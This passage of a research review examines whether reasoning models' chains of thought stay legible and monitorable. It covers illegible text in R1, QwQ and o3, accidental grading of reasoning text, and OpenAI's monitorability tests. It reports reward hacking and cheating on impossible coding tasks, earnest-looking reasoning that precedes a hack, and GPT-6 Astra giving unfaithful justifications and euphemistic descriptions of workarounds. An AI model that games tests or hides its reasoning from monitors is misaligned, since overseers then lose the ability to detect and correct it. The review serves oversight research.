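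Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, keep the reward the same and change how the model learns from it. They distinguish information that reaches the answer through the reasoning text from information that goes straight from the prompt to the answer. A hint, or a loophole described in a prompt, can determine the answer through the second route without appearing in the reasoning. One of their four methods stops the answer tokens from attending directly to the prompt during each weight update. Another leaves the computation unchanged but blocks the learning signal along that direct path, and a third lets only the reasoning tokens contribute to the update. The fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that the model learns not to depend on it too heavily when it answers.

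The experiments covered arithmetic with an unreliable hint, code repair where a model could store the expected test results, and ordinary mathematics with no hint. The training methods made shortcuts and reward hacking more visible in the reasoning text, and in some settings the models were also less likely to follow a wrong hint. The code-repair task resembles the AISI environment, but the AISI prompt described its loopholes, so a model could produce the entire hack directly from the prompt without relying on its reasoning. Blocking that direct path during training should therefore have a larger effect in the AISI environment. Adding a KL penalty would show whether the penalty can still push the reasoning back to an earnest style when the code depends on the content of the reasoning.

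## Observations of the reasoning text of released models

The controlled experiments used small models with known training settings. Released models have had far more outcome training, but their developers publish little about it. Their reasoning text is therefore evidence of what large-scale training can produce, but not of which part of the training produced it.

### Illegible text on science questions

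Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, sampled 14 models' answers to the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. Ten of the models were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3-235B, and six of Anthropic's Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1's text. Jose scored the reasoning for illegibility on a scale that starts at 1, where text above 5 is hard to monitor.

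Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, but these models all returned to clear prose for the final answer. On one chemistry question, R1 begins by restating the problem in plain English. Later it starts to write "benzyne" but produces "benz Sibelius", and near the end it settles on an answer among unconnected words from several languages.

R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78, and the two imitators about 3.3. R1-Zero and R1 scored surprisingly close together, given that only R1's training included steps to make the text readable. Either those steps do little on questions this hard, or the scale is too coarse to show their effect.

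DeepSeek-V3, which R1 and R1-Zero were built on, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose concludes that reinforcement learning probably caused the illegibility. Length confounds this comparison, since V3 wasn't trained to reason at such length and the later parts of a text were much more likely to be illegible. Jose doubts that the models simply lose coherence over long texts, because illegibility was mostly unrelated to model size and the models became coherent again as soon as they began the answer.

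This growth along the text affects a KL penalty because the reference model predicts each token from the text so far, and language models tend to continue in whatever style they find. After a few odd words, the reference model gives the next odd word a higher probability, so the penalty on it shrinks. The penalty should therefore discourage the first odd words most strongly and the long degraded stretch that follows more weakly.

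### Useful text with no advantage

Jose next tested whether QwQ uses its illegible text. He cut each reasoning text where it first scored 6 or higher and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose also describes as a 36% increase in wrong answers. The figures agree if the 53% is relative and the 36% is in percentage points, which would mean accuracy fell from about 68% to about 32%.

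He also sampled QwQ 100 times on every question and checked whether legibility correlated with success within each question. The average correlation was 0.061, which would explain less than half a percent of the variation in success. Some questions had positive correlations and others negative, but with 100 samples per question, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.1 in either direction.

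The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Suppose QwQ attempts one question 100 times, and half the attempts contain illegible passages. In each half, 34 attempts are right, so legibility has no correlation with success. If the illegible attempts are cut off at the first illegible passage, only 16 of them are still right. The cut attempts have lost part of their working, whereas the legible attempts did equivalent work in plain words.

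The 53% may not measure what the illegible words contribute, for two reasons. The cut removes everything after the first illegible chunk, including any readable work that came later. It also closes the reasoning mid-thought, which leaves a text unlike any the model would have written, and a model may do badly on such a text whatever was removed. Jose expects some loss from this and cites earlier work in which training on paraphrased reasoning lowered performance by about 3 to 4%. Paraphrasing changes a text much less than cutting it off, so that figure may understate the effect. A useful control would cut legible texts at the same points. If accuracy fell as far, the illegible passages would be no more important than any other late part of the reasoning.

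Models wrote more illegible text on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for length. They also fail more often on hard questions, so pooling all questions would have made illegible text look harmful even if it had no effect. Jose therefore needed to sample the same question repeatedly.

Jose considers three explanations for the odd words and leans towards vestigial reasoning. Outcome training can turn a word that happened to come before a useful step into a habitual trigger for that step, although the word carries none of its content. If so, a monitor can't recover much from the words, but the model could do as well without them. The second explanation is that the words are a meaningless by-product of unstable training, and the drop in accuracy after the cut is evidence against it. The third is that the models have found a private code more powerful than English, and the absence of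 any advantage is evidence against that.

If he is right, keeping reasoning legible should reduce accuracy only slightly. But Jose warns that many ways of doing so could also train the text to look good without changing how the model reaches its answers. In the AISI coding runs, for example, a KL penalty produced earnest-looking reasoning before a hack.

### The vocabulary of o3 and its successors

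The best-known examples of odd reasoning text come from OpenAI's models. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, published raw reasoning text from o3, a model released that year. One passage includes "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and another reads "Now lighten disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible. Let's craft." METR, another evaluation organisation, published excerpts from GPT-5 that share some of this vocabulary, including "marinade" and "illusions".

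Later examples in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are easier to follow. When asked to solve a physics problem under an odd formatting rule, GPT-5.5 wrote "Need follow weird instruction" and continued in the same clipped style, which is ungrammatical but readable.

Schoen and colleagues compared o3's word frequencies with those of web text from 2017 and found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times more often. An increase of that size would take a word from once in ten million words to about once in 170. The rate was higher on science questions than in tests for scheming, so the odd vocabulary isn't confined to situations where a model might have something to hide. One sceptic had suspected that the published examples were about one-in-a-thousand cases, but withdrew the suspicion after seeing these counts.

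Language mixing is rarer in most of OpenAI's models. Apollo found that 0.016% of GPT-5's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.55% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The foreign words often made sense in context and were more common where the model had fallen into repetitive loops.

A monitor can sometimes still use reasoning text that contains odd vocabulary. In o3's text, "watchers" often refers to the humans overseeing the model, so a monitor that knows this can flag a passage even if it can't understand the rest.

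### Is drift the default?

Some researchers hold that reasoning text drifts away from ordinary language unless something in training rewards staying close to it. They cite R1-Zero's mixed and repetitive text, Jose's results and o3. A co-author of the o3 study argues for a moderate version, in which the model's words gradually change meaning, much as a person's private notes become unreadable to others, but the model doesn't invent a language. Supporters of this version cite an OpenAI post on how models come to reason about being evaluated, which describes terms whose use changed during o3's training.

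The same researcher reports that o3's repeated loops, such as "disclaim disclaim", came mostly from later safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned the model directly on reasoning text. Before that stage, the text was much less garbled, but words had already shifted in meaning. These subtler shifts are therefore better evidence about outcome training than o3's most striking gibberish, which is poor evidence because it mostly came later.

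Others think that much apparent gibberish is ordinary human shorthand that readers misinterpret, and that most of the rest comes from training flaws a developer could fix. One of them examined DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As the reasoning went on, it dropped verbs and the spaces after commas and shortened the animals' names. These abbreviations often saved no tokens, though they look like compression and DeepSeek trained the model with a length penalty. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, but 89 when written out in full.

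A model optimising a code of its own for efficiency would be unlikely to choose abbreviations that use more tokens, but a model imitating people's hurried notes might well do so. The occasional Chinese also suggests imitation. One text contained a phrase that makes no sense as written but sounds the same as the Chinese for "also don't know". People make this mistake when they type phonetically and software converts the spelling into characters. A model doesn't type this way, so it probably learned the mistake from human text.

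This is good evidence against the idea that V3.2 invented a language, but it doesn't explain o3's "overshadow". If the shorthand comes from human notes in the pretraining data, a KL penalty would do little about it, as with R1-Zero's Chinese. A penalty toward a frozen reference should work much better against words whose use changed during training, as in the drift account.

The two sides also disagree about how much independent evidence exists. Sceptics count only two independent sources, Jose's study and OpenAI's models, because later OpenAI models may have learned from the reasoning text of earlier ones. The sceptic who examined V3.2 read hundreds of reasoning texts from open models and could not reproduce Jose's results. Some readers attributed those results to hosting companies running the open models badly. Jose's reply satisfied his defenders but not all of his critics.

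The argument about drift is hard to settle when developers don't disclose how they trained their models. If a model writes clearly, believers in drift can suppose that its developer put some pressure on the reasoning text, and if it writes gibberish, they can treat that as drift. One critic objected that no observation could then count against their view. Believers reply that a legible model with an unknown training history is evidence for neither side. That seems right, but it also means that the many legible open models can't show that clear prose is the natural result of outcome training.

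### What touched Claude's reasoning text

The Claude models are the main exception in Jose's study, and some researchers attribute their clear prose to training that acted on the reasoning text. Participants in the dispute report that Anthropic has said it supervised reasoning text directly during reinforcement learning in models before Claude 4.5. It then stopped, but still began training newer models with examples of reasoning from the older ones.

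Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders could accidentally see the reasoning text in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, criticised Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, and added that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely heavily on monitorability.

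These accounts support the factual premise that Anthropic's training acted on the reasoning text. The accidents can't explain Jose's result, because the affected models came out in 2026, after his study. The earlier deliberate supervision could explain it, but the effect of such training on legibility is hard to predict, since OpenAI's fine-tuning on o3's reasoning text seems to have made the text worse. Claude's reinforcement learning may also have started from unusually clear text and put little pressure on the model to depart from it.

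Using a new automated scanner, OpenAI found that it, too, had accidentally given graders the reasoning text during parts of the training of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small, and Redwood mostly agreed.

Redwood's reservation is about scale. It guesses that the whole training run might have produced ten trillion tokens. If the grader's view of the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the affected attempts, about 1.5 billion tokens received some pressure, roughly as many as in Roger's longest legibility run. Small experiments therefore can't rule out an effect from a share of training that sounds negligible. Redwood also thinks that pressure on outputs that spills over into the reasoning, and reasoning text inherited from earlier models, could easily matter more.

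### Monitorability during reinforcement learning

None of these observations measures whether an overseer can detect what a model is doing, but OpenAI has built tests that do. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave models tasks in which some property of the behaviour could be established separately, then asked a second model, the monitor, to infer that property from the reasoning text. In one group of tasks, the coding problem was impossible, so a program that passed the tests must have cheated. In another, the researchers added something to the prompt, such as a patient's own diagnosis, and asked whether the monitor could tell that it had influenced the answer. A third group used mathematics and physics problems with few valid solutions, and the monitor had to recognise which theorem the model had used.

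The score multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of negatives it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of true cases and clears 80% of negatives scores 0.72, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25. The prose itself is not graded, so strange words lower the score only if they hide something the monitor needs.

Guan and colleagues applied the tests throughout two large reinforcement learning runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Average monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a notable dip in the middle of the Codex-Max run. Monitorability largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the work, concludes that reinforcement learning at that scale didn't materially reduce monitorability, but warns that these are only two data points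 and that larger runs might reduce it.

In these results, more legible reasoning was not always more monitorable. The o3 run produced the strangest published vocabulary without an overall loss of monitorability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the family whose text Jose found legible, had the lowest monitorability of any model that Guan and colleagues compared, below o3. The comparison is limited because it left out tasks that need tools and used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. Guan and colleagues raise the possibility that an OpenAI monitor understands the habits of OpenAI models better than a person or another company's model would.

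In a further experiment, they rewarded a model the size of o4-mini when its later actions were hard to predict from its reasoning. Monitorability dropped sharply, mostly because the reasoning became very short. Later in the run, the length levelled off but monitorability kept falling, and the text turned into single filler words such as "Weasel".

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Shorter text is also the main reason for the decline in monitorability that OpenAI reported in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning text. According to the system card, Astra more often writes short, empty or nearly empty reasoning. In several tests, the gap mostly closes when the two models' texts are equally long.

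Two kinds of task are exceptions, where Astra scored lower even at greater lengths. In one, a patient's opinion changed Astra's diagnosis, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. That reasoning was readable but unfaithful. On impossible coding tasks, Astra's short texts tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording less legible, although it is closer to euphemism than to the gibberish that Jose studied. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but that didn't make up for the loss when they saw everything.

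A KL penalty would have been a weak defence against this, because it accumulates only over the tokens a model writes. Suppose the reference model closes its reasoning immediately in one attempt out of 1,000, and then gets the answer right one time in ten. A model that always skips the reasoning and always answers correctly would incur a penalty of 6.9 nats for the skip and 2.3 for the answer. The total of 9.2 nats is less than the 11.5 for a single stray foreign word in the earlier table.

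The cause of Astra's decline is still unresolved. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of the reasoning text. It has also studied a related change in controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning text. When the reasoning text was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. Unlike in earlier models, controllability grew especially during reinforcement learning, and this growth coincided with a greater ability to solve tasks without reasoning text.

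OpenAI is quite confident that an architecture change didn't cause the rise in controllability. The question came up because Astra uses looped Transformers, in which the network can pass text through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other developers might take the technique further and move more of the reasoning out of the text. A penalty on the probabilities of written tokens wouldn't apply to that computation.

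### What a usable comparison would need

The released models differ in too many ways to show the effect of a KL penalty.

| Model | Reasoning text | KL penalty | Other known influences on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Illegibility score of 4.59 | Very weak, toward a moving reference | Pretraining data mostly in English and Chinese |
| R1 | Illegibility score of 4.30 | Same as R1-Zero | Rewritten examples, language reward, later filtering |
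| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Terse, with occasional Chinese | Varies by domain | Length penalty, language reward |
| o3 | Odd vocabulary and loops | Not disclosed | Safety training on reasoning text |
| Claude models in Jose's study | Legible | Not disclosed | Direct supervision in earlier models |
| GPT-6 Astra | Short, sometimes empty | Not disclosed | No significant direct grading, according to OpenAI |

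Among the DeepSeek models and QwQ, the two in the table with a fully described KL penalty have the highest illegibility scores that Jose reports. This is another reason to doubt that a very weak penalty toward a moving reference protects legibility. But without a version of R1-Zero trained at β = 0, we can't tell whether the penalty made its text slightly more or less legible, or had no effect.

Outsiders lack much more than the value of β. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists direct pressure from monitors, reasoning text that leaks into grading, reasoning outside the text, and shared weights as possible causes of lost monitorability, and adds faulty rewards. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) adds compressed reasoning and training on invented documents. Any of these could differ between two models that an outsider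 compares.

To make the comparisons usable, a developer would have to report, for each stage of training:

- whether there was a KL penalty, with its β, estimator and placement, the reference model, how often the reference was reset, and whether the penalty covered the reasoning text, the output or both
- where the initial reasoning examples came from, including any from earlier models, and how they were filtered
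- any length penalty or token limit
- the share of attempts in which a grader saw the reasoning text, and what instructions the grader had
- any later fine-tuning on reasoning text

This would extend the disclosure of implicit rewards that Golechha and colleagues have asked for. Some of that disclosure depends on developers detecting these rewards as well as being willing to report them, since OpenAI discovered its own accidental grading only after it built a scanner. Developers may also resist publishing the scale of their training. Redwood says OpenAI left this out of its account because it was commercially sensitive.

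Legibility and monitorability scores from the end of each training stage would help most. If OpenAI published these scores for o3 just before and just after its safety training, outsiders could separate the loops that safety training added from the drift that came before it. For a model trained with a KL penalty, the developer should also score the reference model's text.

Some of the measurement tools are already public. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability tests and added results for o3 and several GPT-5 models to the models' system cards. A comparable legibility test would need raw reasoning text, chosen at random and graded by readers from outside the developer's own model family, but that text isn't available for many models. Guan and colleagues had to leave out the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and the Claude 4 series because their developers share only summaries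 of the reasoning, and a summary can be clear even when the original isn't.
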